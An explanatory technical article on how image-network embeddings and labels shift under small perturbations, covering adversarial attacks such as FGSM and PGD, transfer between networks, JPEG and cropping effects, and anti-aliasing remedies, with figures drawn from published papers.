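# Output instability of deep networks under small input perturbations, and training methods that stabilise feature embeddings

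## Embeddings, distances and what counts as an unstable output

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose settings are learned from examples. Given an image, the network turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called the feature embedding, which other software uses to compare, rank or classify images. If a photograph is saved as a compressed JPEG, the copy looks the same to a person and should have nearly the same embedding as the original, and it usually does. Output instability occurs when a small change to the input leaves the content the same but causes a large change in the embedding, or in the label the network computes from it.

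Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that an optimiser can find changes too faint for a person to notice that make an image classifier give a wrong label. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) extended the finding to embeddings in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* and showed that compression, resizing and cropping can cause the same problem without a deliberate search.

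### From pixels to an embedding

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels with three values each, for red, green and blue. Many networks take a grid of 224 × 224, which makes 150,528 numbers. The stored values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 brings them all between 0 and 1. These numbers then pass through a sequence of layers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Fine-grained Image Similarity with Deep Ranking*, write the whole network as one nested function,

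f(x) = gₙ(gₙ₋₁(… g₁(x) …)),

where x is the image and g₁ to gₙ are the layers. Whatever a small change in x does to the output of the first layer, the second layer takes in and passes on.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, which is old and small by present standards and therefore easy to follow. Its first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides small grids of weights, called filters, over its input and records how well each patch matches each filter. According to the sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, the first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, which move four pixels at a time. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Pooling layers keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The network also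 sets negative values to zero, because without a step like this all its layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The convolutional part outputs 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turn these into 4,096 features and then another 4,096. A final matrix converts the last set into 1,000 class scores, one for each kind of object in the training set.

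The scores z₁, …, z₁₀₀₀ can be any numbers. A final step, the softmax, makes probabilities of them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

With three classes and scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If the first two scores change to 1.4 and 1.6, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11, so a change of 0.6 in each of two scores is enough to switch the predicted label from the first class to the second.

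The 4,096 features just before the class scores are an embedding, which anyone can extract by removing the last matrix. An encoder is a network designed to produce embeddings. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled images. Many systems can use the same encoder and so inherit its instabilities.

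### What systems do with the vector

A classifier on top of an encoder can be a single layer, which gives class i the score wᵢ·u + bᵢ for an embedding u. Most other uses need a distance between two embeddings, usually the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

Image search is the plainest case. The search engine computes the embedding of a query picture and returns the images whose embeddings lie nearest. Wang and colleagues trained a network for this on triplets, each with a query q, a positive image p that resembles it, and a negative image n that resembles it less. With D for the squared distance between embeddings, the loss for one triplet is

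max(0, g + D(q, p) − D(q, n)),

which falls to zero once the negative image is farther off than the positive one by the gap g. This task needs finer distinctions than classification does. A black car, a white car and a dark-grey car are all cars, but someone who searches with a picture of the black one usually wants the dark-grey one ahead of the white.

Near-duplicate detection requires a yes-or-no decision rather than the ranking used in search. The usual rule, which Zheng and colleagues also use, declares images a and b near-duplicates when ‖f(a) − f(b)‖₂ < T for a fixed threshold T. *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection* (2019) describes the aim as identifying all possible near-duplicates while limiting false positives from images that merely look alike.

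Many encoders divide each embedding by its own length, so that every vector has length 1 and all of them lie on a sphere. Liu and colleagues give the reason: the length of the vector then cannot affect the systems that use it. For two such vectors u and v the dot product u·v is the cosine of the angle between them, and so

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

For unit-length embeddings u and v, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v). A distance of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.995 and an angle of 5.7 degrees. Perpendicular vectors are 1.41 apart, and the maximum distance is 2. Cosine and Euclidean distance put pairs in the same order, and *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) treats them as interchangeable, but their values differ. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative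 Models*, use the cosine distance 1 − u·v, which is half the squared Euclidean distance, so a cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.45.

### Missed matches and false ones

In *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) extracted millions of illustrations, charts and ornaments from 983,004 scanned volumes of the Harvard Library and looked for repeats with SSCD, the encoder from *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. SSCD gives each picture a unit-length embedding of 512 numbers. Two pictures match when the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.86, which is equivalent to a Euclidean distance of at most 0.53.

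Before settling on SSCD, they compared it with four general-purpose encoders on 376 images containing 70 groups of near-duplicates. For each encoder, they picked the threshold with the best balance of precision (the share of declared matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches found). The last column shows their cosines as distances.

| Encoder | Precision | Recall | Threshold (cosine) | Same threshold as a distance |
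| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSCD | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| CLIP | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

The same distance can mean different things for different encoders. A pair at 0.5 is a match under SSCD's threshold but well outside CLIP's. The scores in all five rows are probably too high, because the sample is small and the thresholds come from the same images as the scores. The scores also mix instability with other causes of error, such as an encoder that never learned to separate two similar engravings. A side experiment comes closer to isolating instability. When Mendez and colleagues resized all pictures to a common size, SSCD's precision was 0.84 and its recall was 0.82. When they padded the pictures instead, precision rose to 0.92 and recall fell to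 0.75.

An invented example with T = 0.5 shows how an unstable embedding causes errors. A is a photograph in an archive, B is a compressed copy of it at distance 0.3, and C is a different photograph of the same square at distance 0.65. The rule correctly matches B to A and rejects C. If compression had instead moved B's embedding to 0.6 from A, the rule would miss the match. Raising T to 0.62 would accept B and still reject C. But if someone then cropped C slightly and the crop's embedding moved to 0.55 from A, the rule would produce a false match at T = 0.62, and no value of T could accept B and reject the crop.

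A single false match can also merge two whole groups, because Mendez and colleagues put a, b and c in one group whenever a matches b and b matches c. Their largest group at the embedding stage held 824,599 decorative items. For the final dataset, they merged pictures only where a second method, which compares short codes for the coarse structure of each picture, agreed with the embeddings.

Whether a given movement of an embedding changes the output depends on the margin of the original decision. By the triangle inequality, if one embedding moves by s, its distance to any fixed embedding changes by at most s, so a pair at distance d stays on the same side of the threshold T as long as s is smaller than the gap between d and T. In ranking, moving the query's embedding can change its distance to both candidates. Two candidates at distances d₁ < d₂ therefore cannot swap places while the query's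 embedding moves by less than half of d₂ − d₁, but they may if it moves further. For the one-layer classifier, class i stays ahead of class j as long as s is less than the difference of their scores divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂.

### The size of a perturbation

The perturbed image is x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. A perturbation budget ε is an upper limit on the chosen norm, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Usually, the values of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1.

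Small changes to each of an image's 150,528 values add up in the ℓ2 norm. If every value shifts by 8/255, about 3% of the range, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number of standard deviation σ to each value, and its ℓ2 norm is very near σ√150,528. At σ = 0.06, which Zheng and colleagues use in an illustration, that is 23.3. The norm hardly varies between draws because the variations in so many independent squares average out. The largest single change in such a draw is typically about 0.27, almost nine times an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

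Neither norm measures what a person notices. Turning a black patch of 7 × 7 pixels white changes 147 values by 1 and has an ℓ2 length of 12.1, about the same as the faint shift of the whole image, yet the patch is easy to see. Conversely, cropping or resizing an image can change essentially all its pixel values while the content stays the same, as Yossef and colleagues point out. Ordinary distortions are therefore better described by the setting of the operation, such as the JPEG quality or the number of pixels cropped, than by a norm.

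### Instability on average and at worst

An output is unstable when x and x′ have the same content but f(x) and f(x′) are far enough apart to change a match, a ranking or a label. Zheng and colleagues write their condition for stability with a two-way arrow, meaning that the distance between x and x′ is small if and only if the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is small. Only the forward direction, from close inputs to close embeddings, describes stability. The reverse would require images with close embeddings to have close pixels too, which often can't hold in similarity search because two photographs of similar cars share few pixel values.

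The forward direction is demanding by itself. To hold a unit-length embedding within 0.1 under every input change of ℓ2 length 12.2, a network has to shrink those changes by a factor of about 120. A network that gives every image the same vector also meets this requirement but is useless, so stability is only worth having together with separation. Yossef and colleagues need both for their watermark, which relies on an embedding that changes little when an image is edited but differs between two images generated from the same prompt. They add that what counts as "the same content" depends on the task, since an embedding of layout can tolerate a change of style, and an embedding of style can tolerate a rearrangement.

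There remains the choice of perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate two cases for classifiers. In the average case one draws a distortion t at roughly its real-world frequency and asks how often the label survives, the mean over t of P[f(t(x)) = f(x)]. In the worst case one takes the minimum of P[f(x + δ) = y] over all δ within a small budget, where y is the correct label. (Read literally, that formula picks a single δ for all images. Attacks normally search for a separate δ for each image, which is harder on the network.) The same division for embeddings is

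average case: the mean over t of ‖f(t(x)) − f(x)‖₂

worst case: the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂.

Their average-case measure for labels is the flip probability. They make short sequences from one image, for instance by sliding it sideways one pixel per frame, and count how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames. The measure doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer for every frame gets a perfect score, even though a network needs to be accurate as well as stable.

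Some measures fall between the two cases. Liu and colleagues vary the strength of one ordinary edit over a realistic range and record the largest distance between any two of the resulting embeddings. This is a maximum, but only over the strength of a single edit that was not chosen to mislead the network. In their experiments, five evenly spaced strengths were enough to come close to that maximum.

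The average case is easy to estimate by sampling, but computing the worst case exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for every test image, according to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst change, since a better attack may find a larger one. A proof can give an upper bound, but only for perturbations within the stated budget, and fog or a change of contrast may lie far outside it. In the same paper's experiments, training against worst-case perturbations made classifiers worse on fog and contrast.

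The same work also proves a link in the other direction. If a classifier makes any errors under Gaussian noise, then small adversarial perturbations of the noisy images must exist. With σ = 0.06 and an error rate of 1%, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.14 of a misclassified image, whereas the noise itself has length 23.3. This result applies to the noisy copies and does not by itself determine how close the nearest error is to the clean photograph.

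## Perturbations chosen to change the output

Random noise seldom produces the inputs on which a network does worst, so an attack has to search for them. The search takes little computation because it uses the same gradient calculation as training. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for one image equals −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct label. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Continuing the calculation back to the input gives the gradient with respect to each pixel value. An attack uses these pixel gradients to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed.

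### The shortest perturbation that reaches a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues start from an image x and a wrong label l, and look for the shortest perturbation r that turns one into the other:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here f(x) is the predicted label and m is the number of pixel values. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one class to the next and gives no hint of which way to move. They therefore replace it with the loss for label l, which falls smoothly as the probability of l rises:

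minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The constant c sets how heavily the length of r is penalised. A large c keeps r near zero, so the label doesn't change, while a small c lets the optimiser reach l with a longer r than it needs. A line search over c looks for the value at which the label only just becomes l. The paper asks for the minimum c, but since c multiplies the length of r, the shortest successful perturbation should come from the largest c that still works. For each c, the perturbation is computed with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The result is approximate because the loss of a deep network has many local minima, and a shorter perturbation may lie in another one.

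The search succeeded for every image tried on every network studied. The paper measures distortion as the root mean square change, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), which is the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values. For AlexNet, distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, that is an ℓ2 norm of about 2.5, roughly a ninth of the norm of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06. In the paper's printed examples, which were picked at random, AlexNet labels every altered image an ostrich.

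They also attacked an encoder trained on about ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They put a simple car detector on top of its features without changing the encoder. Faint changes to the images made the detector miss cars, so the weakness isn't confined to networks that learn their features from labels.

Tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, indicate that a perturbation's direction affects the output far more than its size. One of their networks has two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units, whose outputs follow an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It misclassified none of its training images and 1.64% of test images. Perturbations chosen to change its output, with an average distortion of 0.058, raised its error on the training images to 100%. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. In another test, noise of standard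 deviation 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy stayed at 51%.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS needs many gradients for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, get by with one. Their fast gradient sign method fixes the budget in advance, as an ℓ∞ limit ε, and tries to raise the loss as much as possible within it:

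x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. The attack runs the network on x and backpropagates the loss, which gives one gradient entry per pixel value. It then raises a pixel value by ε where the entry is positive and lowers it by ε where the entry is negative. In practice it also clips any value that leaves the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

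Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best perturbation uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i. Each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so every term is largest when δᵢ has magnitude ε and the same sign as gᵢ. For a gradient of (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, the perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.0062. The middle value contributes little, but it moves as far as the others because moving it doesn't reduce how far they can move. Under an ℓ2 limit it would, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

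To make the network predict a particular wrong label t, the attacker takes a step that decreases the loss for t instead of one that increases the loss for the correct label y. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes this as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t)).

In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007. The photograph looked the same, but GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it a gibbon. On the numerical scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

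On MNIST, a smaller dataset, with a larger budget of ε = 0.25, a one-layer softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. The single step is fast, but a budget of 0.25 allows about four times the distortion that L-BFGS needed for the sigmoid network, so the step is far from the smallest change that would work. People can still read the digits easily because nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to black or white.

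*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that a single-step attack gives an error rate of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, so a larger budget helps little over this range. A likely reason is that the gradient at the clean image describes the loss only close to that image, and a long step goes beyond that region.

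### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The descent is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) From a random starting point x⁰ within the budget, it repeats

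xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value that has gone more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range.

For example, suppose a pixel's original value is 0.40, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, so it may range from 0.37 to 0.43. The random start puts it at 0.42. If its gradient entry is positive, the first step moves it to 0.43. If the entry is positive again, the second step takes it to 0.44 and the projection returns it to 0.43. Because the other pixels also move, the entry can then become negative, which sends the pixel back to 0.42. The fast gradient sign method cannot make such corrections because it takes only one step.

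On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they use 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8, on a 0-to-255 scale. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so a pixel can move from the centre of its allowed range to the edge. They also note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale can turn all images into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

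Projected gradient descent (PGD) can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so Madry et al. (2018) tested how much its result depends on the starting point. For a handful of images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points each. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much worse inputs than PGD does, but concede that there may be isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient steps don't reach.

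The strength of the attack still makes a difference to the measured accuracy. The table gives their results for two networks that they had trained to withstand PGD, which therefore fail less often than ordinary ones. (An ordinary MNIST network of the same design dropped from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single gradient sign step.)

| Perturbation | Accuracy, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8) |
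| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps with 20 restarts (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Someone who tested the CIFAR-10 network only with the fast gradient sign method would overstate its accuracy under attack by at least ten points.

### Transfer between networks

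All these attacks need the network's gradients, which an outsider can't compute without the weights. But the outsider can build a perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and training one network on each. The two networks, A and B, had the same design but shared no training images. They then built perturbations that made A mislabel every test image, with an average distortion of 0.062, and fed the perturbed images to B.

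| Input to network B | Error of B |
| --- | --- |
| Clean test images | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.4% |
| Perturbations built on A, 0.062 | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.7% |
| Perturbations built on A, amplified to 0.1 | 43% |

At their original size, perturbations made for network A hardly transfer to network B. When they are lengthened by about 60% in the same direction, B misclassifies 43% of the images. Amplified perturbations made for B give A an error rate of 27%. One possible explanation is that a minimal perturbation only just crosses A's boundary between two classes, and B's boundary runs roughly parallel to it, a little further out.

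Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples occupy tiny "pockets" that are rare but lie close to almost every image, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. This account is hard to reconcile with the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, because two networks trained on different data would be unlikely to share the same pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues examined the shape of the misclassified region directly by moving a handwritten 4 along its gradient sign direction and recording the class scores at each distance. Beyond a certain distance, the label was wrong over a wide stretch. The plot follows only one line through one image, but it is consistent with the transfer results. If the region is broad, a perturbation built on another network needs only to point roughly the right way and be long enough.

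Different networks also tend to give the same wrong label. When a maxout network and a one-layer softmax classifier both misclassified examples built for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to nearly linear behaviour that both models learn from the same data, but say this doesn't explain all the shared mistakes. Averaging over several networks gives little protection for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues combined the predictions of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts. Perturbations aimed at a single member gave the combined prediction an error rate of 87.9%, against 91.1% for perturbations aimed at all twelve.

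*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes barely visible patterns, each of which changes a network's predicted label for most photographs it is added to. A fairly small set of training images is enough to compute such a pattern, which then also works on new images and other networks.

But perturbations that transfer well between ordinarily trained networks may not transfer well to a network trained differently. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Seven-step PGD lowered its accuracy to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, and to 64.2% when it used an independently trained copy with the same adversarial training. Perturbations from a copy with ordinary training lowered it only to 86.0%.

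### Attacks on the embedding itself

A wrong label reveals only that an image has crossed a class boundary. Its embedding may have moved a little or a lot. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the embedding directly. They take a source image x and an unrelated guide image g, and look for a faint perturbation of the source that gives it the guide's internal representation:

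minimise ‖φₖ(x + δ) − φₖ(g)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε,

where φₖ is the output of layer k. The attacker computes φₖ(g) once and keeps it as a fixed target. From then on the procedure resembles the earlier attacks. The network computes the representation of the current image, backpropagation turns the squared distance to the target into a gradient for every pixel, and L-BFGS adjusts the pixels within the budget, usually 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

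This objective uses no labels or class scores. The guide's embedding replaces the target label, so the attack applies to any encoder whose gradients the attacker can compute, even one without a classifier. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) includes it among the attacks on face recognition, where systems often decide by comparing embeddings.

Sabour and colleagues worked mainly with CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and with its last layer of 4,096 features before the class scores. Perturbations limited to 5/255 left on average 32% of the original distance between source and guide. This fell to 12% at 10/255 and 5% at 25/255. Perturbations were less effective at early layers, and at the second convolutional layer 66% of the distance remained at 10/255.

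The altered image also tends to have the same nearest neighbours as the guide. In a test on 100 random pairs of source and guide, the altered image and the guide shared all three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs, and at least two in 95%. In one illustration, a photograph of a car is altered to have almost exactly the activations of a photograph of a dog. A search engine that relied on these features would presumably return pictures of dogs for the car. The predicted label usually changes to the guide's as well, although the attack never uses labels. In another test with 100 pairs, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never the source's.

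The altered images seem difficult to detect from their embeddings alone. These embeddings looked ordinary when compared with those of real photographs near the guide, both under a local statistical model and in the angles between neighbouring points. Embeddings of images from a label attack like that of Szegedy and colleagues fitted in less well with the embeddings around them.

On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images, but usually not as the guide's class. An attacker without the encoder's weights may therefore find it easier to cause a missed match than a false match with a chosen picture. The method also had trouble with handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it sometimes needed perturbations large enough to make traces of the guide visible. It often failed on the same feature layer of a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles.

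Hand-designed features can be manipulated in the same way. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites earlier work by Tatu and colleagues on SIFT, which describes local image structure, in which adversarial noise gave any two images nearly identical descriptions. Sabour and colleagues also found that their attack worked on CaffeNet with random weights, and in one version it worked as well at the 4,096-feature layer as it did on the trained network. They conclude that the architecture may be partly responsible.

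An attacker who only wants to break a match needs no guide. The attacker can search within the budget for the δ that moves the embedding furthest from its original position, using the worst-case measure of instability as the attack objective. The search needs a random start because the squared distance is at its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for encoders that generates its perturbations in this way, without labels.

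Xing and colleagues found that the problem persists in CLIP, a widely used encoder. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of short texts, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and choosing the text with the highest cosine similarity. Averaged over 14 datasets, its accuracy on clean images was 62.03%. With ε = 1/255, a single step on the brightness scale, ten-step PGD reduced this to 3.06%, and AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, reduced it to 0.05%. Xing and colleagues built the perturbations with CLIP's own gradients and the correct labels, which requires access to the weights, so the results don't measure transfer to commercial systems whose weights are secret.

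In the same tests, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned for robustness kept 37.93% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, so an unstable encoder can look stable even under PGD.

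## Instability under ordinary image processing

Ordinary processing such as JPEG compression can also change an image's embedding substantially, even though it isn't designed to do so. Zheng and colleagues compared photographs with JPEG copies saved at quality 50, on a scale that runs to 100. In some cases, the embeddings of a photograph and its copy were about as far apart as those of two dissimilar images. *Towards Robust Deep Learning* (Zheng, 2018) shows a case in which GoogLeNet placed a dissimilar pair closer together than an almost identical one.

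Labels can be just as unstable. A classifier gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one video frame and 63% in a neighbouring frame that looks identical to a person. Software that tags an animal only above 50% would tag the fox in just one of the two frames.

Zheng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, and most images are affected less. They compared 650,000 pictures from Google Image Search with their JPEG copies at quality 50. The embeddings were less than 0.1 apart in 76% of the pairs and further apart in the other 156,000 or so. The effect on search results was small. Their ranking score, the number of correctly ordered triplets minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, fell from 7,312 on the original images to 7,286 on the compressed ones. The worst distortion they tried, shrinking the images to 30,000 pixels, lowered it by about 2%, to 7,160. The Inception classifier's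 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.8% to 75.1% at JPEG quality 50, and to 61.1% at quality 10, where the damage is easy to see.

### What compression, resizing and cropping do to the pixels

JPEG software divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat one to something like a fine checkerboard. It then divides each weight by a step size and rounds to a whole number. With a step of 10, a weight of 37 is stored as 4 and decoded as 40. Fine patterns generally get larger steps, so many of their weights round to zero, and a lower quality setting enlarges the steps. Because every weight affects the whole block, the rounding errors spread over it as a faint, irregular texture. Zheng and colleagues had to amplify this texture fivefold to show it clearly in print.

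Making a thumbnail merges several neighbouring pixels into one. The network expects a fixed input size, so the software rescales both the thumbnail and the original to that size. Smooth areas such as sky barely change, but dark and light pixels mix at edges, so the difference between the two versions looks like an outline drawing of the scene.

Cropping also changes the image mostly along its edges, but by moving them. Suppose we trim ten columns from the right of a picture 224 pixels wide and stretch the remaining 214 back to 224. A point 200 pixels from the left moves to about 209. If that point lies on the outline of a dark object against a bright wall, some pixel values there change by almost the full range, although the picture looks nearly the same.

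### One-pixel shifts and aliasing

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so moving the picture one pixel to the right should move the layer's output one pixel to the right. If the network then averages each feature over all positions, as ResNet-50 does, the result should not change, apart from effects at the border. But to save computation, most convolutional networks also subsample, keeping only every second value at several stages. Which values they keep depends on where the picture sits on the pixel grid.

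*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max-pooling takes the larger value of each successive pair and produces 0 1 0 1. If the row shifts right by one place, wrapping the last value around to the front, every pair contains a 1 and the result is 1 1 1 1. The sum, which a final averaging step would use, doubles from 2 to 4.

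The sampling theorem explains when this happens. Samples preserve a signal only if there are at least two per cycle of its fastest variation. Faster variation appears in the samples as a false, slower pattern, which is called aliasing. The false pattern depends on where the samples fall, so it changes when the signal shifts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) proves that if a feature map meets the theorem's condition, its sum over the sampling grid stays the same under any shift. Deep networks usually don't meet it. In InceptionResNetV2, the subsampling steps multiply to a factor of 60, so exact invariance can be expected for only one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts.

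Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet images with six trained networks. In one test, they cut a square from each image, resized it to the network's input size, and compared its predicted label with that of a square one pixel further along the diagonal. In another, they shrank the image to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed. The networks come from Keras and PyTorch, two software libraries that supply separately trained versions.

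| Network | Moved crop | Small picture moved on black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

Moving the small picture changed the Keras ResNet-50's probability for the top class by 9 percentage points on average, so near-ties between two classes don't explain these changes. The sensitivity also increases with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the features of intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label in fewer than 5% of cases at the early layers and more often at layers closer to the output.

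The networks had not been trained on small pictures against black backgrounds, and Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that this contributed to the instability. When the pasted picture was close to the network's usual input size, the label changed about 10% of the time instead of 30%. But ordinary crops also changed the label nearly 30% of the time for the least typical photographs, and almost never for those that closely resembled training images. ImageNet photographers tend to put a dog's face large and central, and the networks seem to have learned invariance to shifts only for pictures framed that way.

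### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before discarding samples, which removes fast variation. Zhang noticed that max-pooling can be split into two steps, taking the larger of every two neighbours and then keeping every second result. The first step turns the example row into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. Shifting the input only shifts this row, so the instability comes from the second step. Zhang therefore adds a blur between the two steps. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ on each value and its neighbours, the row becomes 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75. Keeping every second value now gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for one position of the picture and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the other. The two results still differ, but by less than before, and both add up to 3.

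On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave two randomly shifted versions of the same image the same label in 89.2% of cases. Adding a blur over five values to the network raised agreement to 91.3%, removing about a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although a blur discards information. Doubling the number of layers without a blur improved agreement by only 0.6 points. The blur helped much more on the small CIFAR-10 images, where it raised agreement from 88.1% to 96.3% for a VGG network trained without shifted copies.

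Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks themselves and found only a modest improvement. Shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed the label about 15% of the time. They point out that a blur guarantees invariance only if everything after it is linear. In their example, a single spike is blurred and then subsampled, which gives 0 4 4 0 or 1 6 1 0 depending on the spike's position. Both sum to 8, but if the next operation sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6. A blurred network's stability therefore depends on the weights it learns.

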